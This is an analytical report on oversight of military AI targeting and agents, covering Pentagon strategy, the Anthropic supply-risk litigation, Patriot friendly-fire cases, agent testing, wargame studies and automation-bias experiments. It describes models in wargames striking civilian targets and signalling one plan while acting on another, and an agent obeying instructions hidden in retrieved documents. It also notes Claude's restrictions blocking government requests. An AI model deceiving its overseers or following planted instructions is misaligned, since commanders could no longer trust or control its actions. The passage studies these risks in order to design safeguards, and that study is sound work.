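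Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell used similar reasoning in February 2026. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, a separate promise not to do either would add little.

But software can be used lawfully and still be inaccurate. A commander who reasonably relies on an inaccurate civilian-harm estimate may break no law, even if civilians die as a result. US policy also permits autonomous weapons, most of them after senior review, but a particular model may not be reliable enough to control one even when its use is lawful. Courts and investigators mostly act after the harm, while the authorization check is meant to happen before it.

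### What the January 2026 strategy orders

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out the policy in a memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race and tells senior leaders that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where a model's behaviour does not fully match what its makers and users intend.

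| Subject | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| New models | Deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and make this a primary criterion when buying them |
| Agents | Develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, with a first demonstration by users within six months |
| Obstacles | Create a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute |
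| Data | Justify within seven days any refusal to give data to the Chief Digital and AI Office |
| Contracts | Add "any lawful use" language to all contracts for AI services within 180 days |
| Exercises | Review the funding of exercises that do not meaningfully use AI |

The order on agents, a project called Agent Network, is the one most relevant to headquarters software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little prompting. Hegseth wants agents to help "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. He does not specify which of the steps agents help with must be approved by a person. Directive 3000.09 would govern any weapon at the end of the chain, but most of the chain is decision support.

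The Barrier Removal Board could matter even more for oversight. Hegseth includes testing, certification and security approvals among the possible "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The board cannot waive the assessments under section 1533, because an act of Congress requires them, but it could waive action patterns that existed only as department policy. It could presumably also waive the specialist audit for a system that somebody wanted quickly.

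The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a Navy strategy that accepts the same trade-off between speed and alignment. The Navy would run AI agents aboard warships even when an enemy had cut communications and a central body's recall orders could not reach them. An "AI War Council" would approve in advance some wartime changes to the rules on data sharing, classification and deployment. Like the supporters of action patterns, the Navy wants to settle questions before the fighting starts, but it would do so in order to change the rules faster.

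### The 30-day goal in Congress

Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the 30-day goal into law. The Pentagon would have to set up a process for evaluating, authorising and deploying AI systems, and aim to have them on its shared platforms within 30 days of their becoming publicly available. The section would set no penalty for taking longer, but Congress would receive a progress report each year from 2027 to 2030.

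The draft is more cautious than Hegseth's memo. It would require security reviews and adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and it would keep every existing rule on test and evaluation. The department would save time mainly by standardising the work and reusing earlier approvals. Reusing an approval makes sense for a server whose security has not changed, but less so for a model that identifies what is under a camouflage net, because a new version could give completely different results.

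A month may be long enough for a serious audit if the force pays for one. If testing one pair of action patterns takes an hour, five people working full time could test all 780 pairs in a library of 40 patterns against a new model in about a month. They would miss some faults, and real tests might take much longer than an hour each. Still, a force could meet part of the demand for speed by hiring more testers rather than cutting tests.

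### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

The best-known performance figure comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which tested the Maven Smart System in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sensors on one screen, uses AI to identify possible targets and sends them for approval. In a 2024 case study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the efficiency of the 2003 US targeting operation in Iraq, which had employed more than 2,000.

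The corps itself made this comparison between its exercises and a past war, and no one timed two teams on the same targets. In 2003 the staff faced a real enemy across a whole country, while an exercise covers a limited area and its organisers know where the targets are. Sensors, networks and guided weapons also improved over the next two decades, so AI does not account for the whole difference. The 20 people are only the cell at the end of the process, and do not include the engineers, data specialists and distant analysts it relies on.

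The comparison also measures output per person, not how many nominations were wrong or how well people estimated civilian harm. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth as much human working time. Some of the lost time was spent copying coordinates between systems, and losing that does no harm, but some was presumably spent noticing that something looked odd.

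Even so, the result is useful evidence for this view. Twenty targeting staff can work from a small headquarters that moves often and is harder to hit, whereas 2,000 need a large base. If the true saving was only tenfold, the same work would have taken 200 people, which is still a large military advantage.

### AI in the campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Fox News reports that the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the campaign and has said that humans made the final decisions. That wording does not identify the tools or their uses.

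In March, the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that planners had used Maven with a built-in large language model, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The combined system reportedly suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a judicial order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, the day before the campaign began, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. It is therefore well established that the department still had Claude when the bombing started, but Claude's part in choosing any particular target is much less certain.

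The campaign shows that a large force was willing to rely on such software in a major war, but it is not evidence that light oversight helped, because there appears to be no public record of how many recommendations commanders rejected, how much time the software saved or what a slower process would have missed. The pace of the campaign also doesn't show how well people caught errors, including any that contributed to the strike on the school at Minab.

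### Who may set limits, the supplier or the state

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to a long dispute with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin recounts its origins in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its remaining restrictions. Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

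Hegseth saw the two restrictions as an attempt to gain a veto over operations. The most worrying evidence for his view is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. No commander would want a strike to depend on reaching a software company by phone. Joel Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, argues more generally in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it.

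Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The two restrictions were also only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. It could have exercised a veto only through a lawsuit or by refusing to supply the next version.

But a supplier also sets limits when it trains a model. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One such case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Lin attributed it to the agency using the commercial Claude instead of the version for national security customers.

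On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March and relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

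| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Northern District of California | Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The judges refused to suspend the label under the other law while the case continued |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims and set the label aside |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the label under the other law by 2 votes to 1 |

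The rulings can coexist partly because the laws define the risk differently. The law Lin considered concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law the D.C. Circuit considered covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas held that this second definition requires no bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", read beside words such as "sabotage", meant deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

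The judges disagreed about the government's motives too. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism. She noted that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the formal decision to say they were "very close" to a deal, which he would be unlikely to tell a company the government believed was a saboteur. Katsas and the third judge, Neomi Rao, concluded that the department had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term.

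They also differed on how much protection testing provides. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but in California it later relied on the risk that a future version might be faulty or "poisoned". Lin noted that the department and outside cloud companies test each new version before use, and that the government had not explained why this testing would miss a problem. The D.C. majority answered that the department would always need updates and that Anthropic's training would shape every one.

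On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. A rehearing is likely, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

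Neither court said that a supplier may dictate how the military uses AI. Lin rejected the punishment but wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier. The objection to a private veto therefore does little to weaken the case for the four-part oversight design, in which commanders and the state's own specialists set the limits. Wei and Shu want the state to own the control layers for much the same reason. But a supplier may know better than anyone where its model fails. Specialists would need that knowledge for their audits, and a company that fears losing its contracts may be slower to volunteer it.

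### Whether commanders will use what they cannot bound

Critics reply that light oversight could slow adoption, because commanders will not field a system whose limits nobody can state. The Aegis operators who did not trust their system to engage by itself are an example.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic helps the critics. It excluded Claude partly because it was unsure that the model would perform as needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Yet the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other black-box model. The same uncertainty must then apply to any replacement, which is a reason to test every model thoroughly before a headquarters depends on it.

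Supporters of speed answer that commanders learn a system's limits by using it. Hegseth wants the department to give operators software, gather their feedback within days and issue fixes faster than an enemy can adapt. A staff that has used a tool every night for three months may well know its faults better than an auditor who examined it for a week. Commanders can also set their own limits, such as using a new model only for drone routes until they trust it. And formal approval can create false confidence, since auto-fire was an approved mode on the Patriot battery that killed an American pilot.

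This answer is convincing for mistakes that do little harm and are easy to see. If the software sends a drone to the wrong field, the operator notices and recalls it. Feedback from a bad strike comes after people have died, and it may not come at all if nobody investigates the site. If the software fails to nominate a launcher as a target, operators get no feedback until the launcher fires, and perhaps not even then.

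The answer also depends on commanders being free to stop using a tool they distrust. Under its strategy, the Department of War will decide which AI projects keep their funding based largely on figures for usage and mission impact, and an exercise that makes little use of AI may lose money. So high usage could mean that commanders trust the software or that they are protecting their budgets.

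## Can lawful military action be specified in advance?

Software can easily apply a rule against firing into a marked area, because it only has to compare two sets of coordinates. Nobody has written an equally simple rule for when civilian harm becomes excessive. Supporters of advance approval and supporters of the commander's judgement disagree largely about how many military decisions can be covered by rules as simple as the first.

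Rules on the use of force fall roughly into three classes. Fixed limits, such as no-strike lists, boundaries and permitted weapons, need only be checked against a record. Classification rules require deciding what something is, such as whether a vehicle is military. Weighing rules, which include proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, require judging how much one thing matters against another. In the fictional brigade's case, an artillery strike on the two vehicles at the farm would have to satisfy all three classes of rule.

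### Fixed limits

The authorization check can confirm that the farm lies inside the brigade's area, that it is not on the no-strike list and that the commander has released the guns. The results do not depend on who is on duty, and testers can try every boundary before the fighting starts. Three of the six fields in an action pattern (area and time limits, required authority, and expiry) consist mostly of rules that can be checked this way. These rules are also the easiest for an enemy to learn and exploit.

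The record can still be wrong. If a clinic moved into the farm last night and nobody has added it to the no-strike list, the check will pass the draft. The rule is clear, but the computer doesn't have the fact needed to apply it. The specialists could require staff to confirm every evening which nearby buildings are in use, but the list would still miss a clinic that arrived at midnight.

Faulty equipment causes similar trouble. In December 2024 a US Navy ship in the Red Sea shot down one of the Navy's own jets. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found key systems had been failing for weeks. A pattern should therefore list working sensors and communications among its preconditions.

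### Classification rules

Even if the farm passes all the fixed limits, the brigade still has to establish whether the vehicles are a rocket launcher and its supply truck or two farm machines. The strike pattern requires two independent sources to have identified the target, and the specialists might add a minimum confidence score of 0.8. Software can test whether a score exceeds 0.8, but a farm machine could score above that and pass, or a launcher could score below it and fail.

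Santoro's argument that a model can use whatever cues guide a soldier works best for rules of this class. An experienced analyst recognises a launcher by its outline and tracks, a model can learn the same cues, and testers can measure how often it is wrong. But that error rate applies to the terrain, weather and enemy in the test footage. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a military operating environment. Specialists who approve a classification rule are therefore predicting that conditions in the field will resemble those in the tests.

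### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

That prediction failed twice during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A US Patriot battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles. They saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) coming straight at them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they responded to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending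 Tornado met every criterion.

The Tornado did not answer the signal, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning its crew. A simpler, unencrypted signal might have identified the aircraft, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

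The crew had followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that they had fired in perceived self-defence and had not been negligent. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

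This case offers some support for both views. A specialist audit for Iraq might well have narrowed the criteria, which no crew could have done in a minute. But programmers had fixed the criteria in advance, and the aircrew died even though they did nothing wrong in the air and the ground crew obeyed the rules. For anyone writing an action pattern, the most useful detail is that the computer treated a missing reply as a sign of a missile, although a broken transponder doesn't reply either. A better pattern would treat missing information as a reason to ask a person, at least when there is time.

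On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. Central Command did not explain what had fooled the operators. In the CNAS account, by contrast, a battery in auto-fire mode responded to a missile that did not exist.

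If Central Command's account is right, it counts against the brigade's strike pattern, which relies on two sources agreeing. The two batteries agreed, but they had the same type of equipment, so even with separate radars, a shared weakness could cause the same error in both and look like confirmation.

Classification errors can also do serious damage even when they are very rare. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, while engaging only nine enemy missiles. The brigade would have the same problem. If its software examines 4,000 civilian vehicles for every launcher and mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for launchers, it will wrongly flag four vehicles for each real launcher.

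The board still considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles, and thought the automation it criticised would have suited a heavy missile attack. It recommended giving operators more control, which would also have required different training. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles for the decline of some skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

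### Weighing rules

Now suppose the vehicles are a launcher and its supply truck. The software estimates four civilian deaths. Whether that is excessive depends partly on what the launcher is about to do, because the treaty text Dorsey quotes refers to a "concrete and direct military advantage". The launcher may be preparing to fire on a bridge that hundreds of people will cross at dawn, or it may have no rockets left. Specialists writing the pattern a month earlier could not have known which, and even if they had, they would have had no agreed scale for weighing the threat to the bridge against the four deaths.

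The pattern can decide extreme cases. If several recent sources show nobody near the vehicles, there are no expected deaths or injuries to weigh, and the main remaining questions are about classification and property damage. If the estimate is 200 deaths for one empty truck, the check can block the draft without overriding any reasonable judgement. In cases between these, the pattern can only send the draft to the commander.

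Feasible precautions raise the same difficulty. The specialists can require a fresh look at the road before any strike, but they cannot decide in advance whether another ten minutes of observation is feasible tonight, because that depends on how soon the launcher will fire and what else the drone is protecting. A pattern could instead require the draft to list the precautions still available and how long each would take, so that the commander would at least see the choice.

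Assaad and Dorsey write that designers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage estimation into these systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible. The second claim is convincing for judging whether expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, but it goes too far for collateral damage estimation, since software can block a draft that lacks an estimate or send high estimates to a higher commander.

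Their more troubling argument is that Lavender and Gospel, systems Israel has reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could both in principle pass a formal legal review. In their view, the problem lies less in the design than in how a force uses the systems, including the speed and number of targets. By the same reasoning, a pattern might be lawful when the brigade uses it five times a night but unsafe at 500, when nobody has time to check. The specialists could address part of this problem with a fixed cap on nominations per hour.

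### Blocking clear violations and referring the rest

A supporter of action patterns can accept all of this, because a pattern does not have to decide every case if it blocks clear violations, allows plainly harmless actions and refers everything else to the commander. The commander would then have fewer drafts to read and more time for the difficult ones.

The argument for blocking is strong. A check that stops every draft aimed at a listed hospital does some good even if it cannot recognise an unlisted one. It also takes no judgement away from the commander, because no reasonable commander wants to approve such a draft by accident.

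Referring a case depends on the system detecting that the case falls outside its patterns. Software can easily detect some gaps, such as 18 minutes without sensor coverage of the road or a disagreement between two sources. But the brigade's computer cannot distinguish a farm with an unlisted clinic from an ordinary farm. Similarly, the Tornado satisfied every criterion even though it was not what the people who wrote the criteria were trying to describe, so the computer had nothing to flag.

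An instruction to "refer anything unusual" doesn't solve the problem, because the specialists then have to define "unusual", and that definition is another classification rule with its own errors. They could lower the threshold for referral, but the commander would then receive more ordinary cases, and if the system referred nearly everything, this design would save little time.

### Testing AI agents in command and control

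The assumption is harder to defend for AI agents, because they choose their own steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO. It identified eight assumptions behind those practices, all of which agents weaken. These include the assumptions that testers can define the system's possible behaviour, that repeated trials are comparable and that parts behave the same way in combination as they do alone.

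Testers normally sort cases into groups and try a few from each, assuming that the members of a group behave alike. One of the paper's hypothetical examples shows how that assumption can fail. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester could put them in the same group and try only the harmless one. An action pattern that allowed the system to propose "reassigning a unit" would also fail to distinguish between them.

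Memory is another difficulty, because an agent that keeps a picture of the battlefield across shifts may store its own guesses alongside sensor observations. In the brigade, the software might infer at 2 am that the farm is empty, and at 6 am the relieving officer would find "empty" on the map with no sign that it was a guess. The software has not changed, so its hash still matches and nobody orders a new test.

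Combining approved parts can also create new faults. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two models together and obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone had complied in less than 3 per cent of cases. They also discuss a proposal for separate agents to check the messages between other agents. Such checks can catch a malformed message or an impossible value, but they miss correctly formatted content that is wrong, such as a report of a launcher at a farm that has only tractors.

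The paper still argues that testers can support narrow claims if the methods mature. A force might show that an agent works acceptably in one defined role, that software checks its most consequential actions against written rules before they take effect, and that its results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. The evidence would need an expiry date. This position is close to the case for action patterns, but with much less confidence about everything outside them.

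The idea of a defined role comes partly from automated driving, where developers state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A battlefield is harder to describe, and an enemy will try to change it. The paper's evidence is also indirect, drawn from public documents and interviews with about a dozen people the researchers knew, not from tests. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The Pentagon will need methods of this kind to deliver the "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" it promised when it launched Agent Network in June 2026.

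### Language models in wargames

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated conflicts, but not whether they can recognise the limits of an action pattern. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models command forces and choose targets. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

| Study | Models | Runs | Results |
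|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 90 simulations across three regions | All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%; the average simulated casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late turns |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | With no deadline, Claude won every game against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none; with a deadline, Claude won 33% and GPT-5.2 won 75% |

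Drinkall's results varied widely by model. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. A fixed limit could have blocked these strikes because the researcher had already labelled which targets were civilian. That supports the case for an external check, but in a real headquarters somebody would first have to label the targets correctly.

The rise in accepted casualties is harder to stop with a pattern. If the specialists set a ceiling of 50 deaths, the average could climb from about 17 to about 28 without exceeding it. They would need to examine sequences of decisions and test the software over a long simulated campaign instead of on separate questions.

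Payne's results suggest that testers who leave out time pressure could also badly misjudge a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. However, the evidence for this change comes from only 12 games against other models, and a win rate does not measure whether a decision was lawful.

The models' public signals in those games also did not match their actions. The game encouraged this, since they faced an opponent and each turn required a public signal and a private action. Still, the mismatch is another reason for the authorization check to ignore a model's stated aims.

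*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which language models ran eight simulated nations for 14 days and chose from 27 preset actions. The researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models escalated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended such testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

These wargames did not measure how a brigade's targeting software would perform. The models were general-purpose products playing national leaders or directing whole forces, and developers have since released stronger ones. The wargames are therefore more useful for designing tests than for predicting what any current system would do. At a minimum, the specialists should repeat each scenario, vary the deadline and run the campaign long enough for behavior to change.

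### When the model misreads the commander

Even a model that stays within every pattern may pursue the wrong aim. Suppose the brigade commander writes, "Keep the north road clear until dawn." The commander means that refugees must be able to leave by it, so nobody should block it or fire near it. The model takes the order to mean that vehicles should stay off the road. It sends the drone to look for vehicles, reports each one it finds and nominates those that look military.

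Each of these steps could be valid. The drone stays within its time limit, two sources identify each target, and the proposals arrive in the right format. The authorization check cannot compare the proposals with what the commander intended. The mistake might not become obvious until the system drafts a strike beside the refugees.

Language models are prone to such errors because they have to turn a short instruction into many smaller tasks. The model may have only the instruction to work from, whereas an officer who had attended the evening briefing would know why the road mattered. Sahoo explains that each step of the model's reasoning can place the instruction in a new context before the model acts. If the model hands tasks to other agents in ordinary language, each agent interprets the words again.

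An enemy can encourage the error. False reports of armoured vehicles on the north road would make the hostile reading of "clear" seem more sensible, even though the order was genuine. Richard and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will retrieve. A document from a captured phone might contain an instruction to ignore a certain building. The agent may treat it as an order rather than data, and a check on the file's format would find nothing wrong.

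Staff may struggle to tell from the system's results whether it has misinterpreted the commander. If a road suddenly moves to the top of its priority list, the cause may be new intelligence or a misinterpretation, and the list could look the same in both cases.

Armies reduce misunderstandings between people with a backbrief, in which subordinates tell the commander how they intend to carry out an order. The brigade could require the same of its software, and a reply such as "I will look for vehicles on the north road and nominate them" would reveal the mistake in seconds. Sahoo's test of whether a system interprets orders as intended could measure how often such mistakes occur before deployment. Both methods are incomplete because a model may describe one plan and follow another, and its interpretation can change after the commander has approved it.

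### Tests that would settle the matter

The most direct test would use real decisions. A force could have the specialists write patterns from its targeting records for one period, then apply those patterns, unchanged, to 1,000 later decisions. The software would receive only the data that staff had at the time. Lawyers and operators who did not know what happened afterwards would judge which cases the patterns could properly settle and which needed a person. No trial of this kind appears to have been published, and the results in the table are invented.

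| | The patterns could settle it | It needed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The system applied a pattern | 570, all correctly | 20 |
| The system referred the case | 30 | 380 |

In this example the patterns correctly covered 57 per cent of decisions. The system recognised 380 (95 per cent) of the 400 cases that needed a person. The 20 it missed matter most, because they are cases that the software classed as ordinary, as with the Tornado. Missing 20 cases would be tolerable if the result were unnecessary drone flights, but not if it were strikes near unlisted clinics. The force should also test experienced officers on the same cases, since a system that misses 20 may still be better than a tired staff that misses 40.

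Even if the system missed none of 400 such cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.75 per cent. Because the system's answers can vary, testers would also have to run each case many times, including with false data and tighter deadlines.

The records may be poor. A headquarters that never investigated a strike site may not know whether its decision was right, and old files seldom include targets that nobody noticed. The force could reduce this problem by running the software alongside a working staff for several months, hiding the software's output from the staff, and recording the facts as they emerged.

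The judges will also sometimes disagree, as people with military expertise did in research that the ICRC's experts discussed. If they split evenly on 150 of the 1,000 cases, nobody could show that even perfect software had decided those cases correctly. The force would have to choose whose judgement the software should follow, or leave those decisions to the commander at the time.

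## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

All four views rely at some point on a person noticing that the software is wrong. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, as writing during the Iran campaign that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The protection this gives depends on how many wrong recommendations those humans reject.

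Suppose the fictional brigade's software makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 5 through, and one who catches a fifth lets 8 through. Reviewers also reject some sound recommendations, and one who rejected everything would catch every error, so the table includes both kinds of mistake. The figures are invented.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound recommendations rejected, of 90 | Total approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
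|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5.6% |
| Hurried | 2 | 2 | 96 | 8.3% |
| Tossing a coin | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |

A reviewer who approves or rejects strikes by flipping a coin can catch as many errors as a careful reviewer, but the strikes approved this way are as likely to be wrong as strikes that nobody reviewed.

### Why a second look at the same data adds little

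Suppose 6 of the 10 errors come from bad data, such as an old map that lists the farm as empty, and the other 4 come from the software misreading good data. A reviewer who sees only the data the software used could catch those 4, for instance by recognising a tractor in the video. The reviewer would miss the other 6, however carefully they looked, because they would be relying on the same bad data. Adding more reviewers with the same screen would not help, but phoning the liaison officer might.

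Reviewers also cannot overrule the software's removal of options they never see. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence publication, contrasts this problem with classic automation bias, in which the commander can see the alternatives but gives the machine's choice too much weight. Training a commander to be more sceptical could help only with automation bias.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

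*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 test of automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

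In a survey of 9,000 people, those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Only 25 respondents answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, so the results are weak evidence about experts.

In May 2025, Horowitz and Kahn repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

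| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which the person switched after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Rounds in which the person switched after advice from a source still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

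If these rates held at the brigade, cadets would let about 1 of the 10 errors through and the public about 2. But the experiment made errors unusually easy to catch. Participants had a guide to the three features, and in the easier rounds they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the answer. A targeting officer will often be unable to verify the system's answer either.

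The cadets' advantage may come from their military training, but the comparison can't establish that. The academy selects its students, and they were better at the task before they received any advice. The public sample also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. None of those three factors had a significant effect of its own, which makes it harder to attribute the advantage to the academy's teaching about AI in particular.

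The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But their count for cadets, 516, is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (2,360 × 0.44 ÷ 2 ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include cadets who were right the first time and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

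The cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the source of the advice, human or AI, had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the label is accurate, but in the experiment it wasn't, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. An audit could mislead trained staff in the same way if it had missed a fault or if the software had changed since.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

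In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of these studies on military personnel, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel. According to the abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

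*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was larger when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the researchers found no automation bias in this setting, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

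This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. It is much weaker evidence that they catch errors, because the experimenters compared approval rates for two sources of advice. Suppose staff approve 70 of 100 strikes when an officer proposes them and 60 of the same 100 when software does. The 10 extra refusals might be of wrong strikes, sound ones or a mixture. Similarly, an explanation that raises approvals from 60 to 70 helps only if the additional strikes are sound.

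### What makes errors easier or harder to catch

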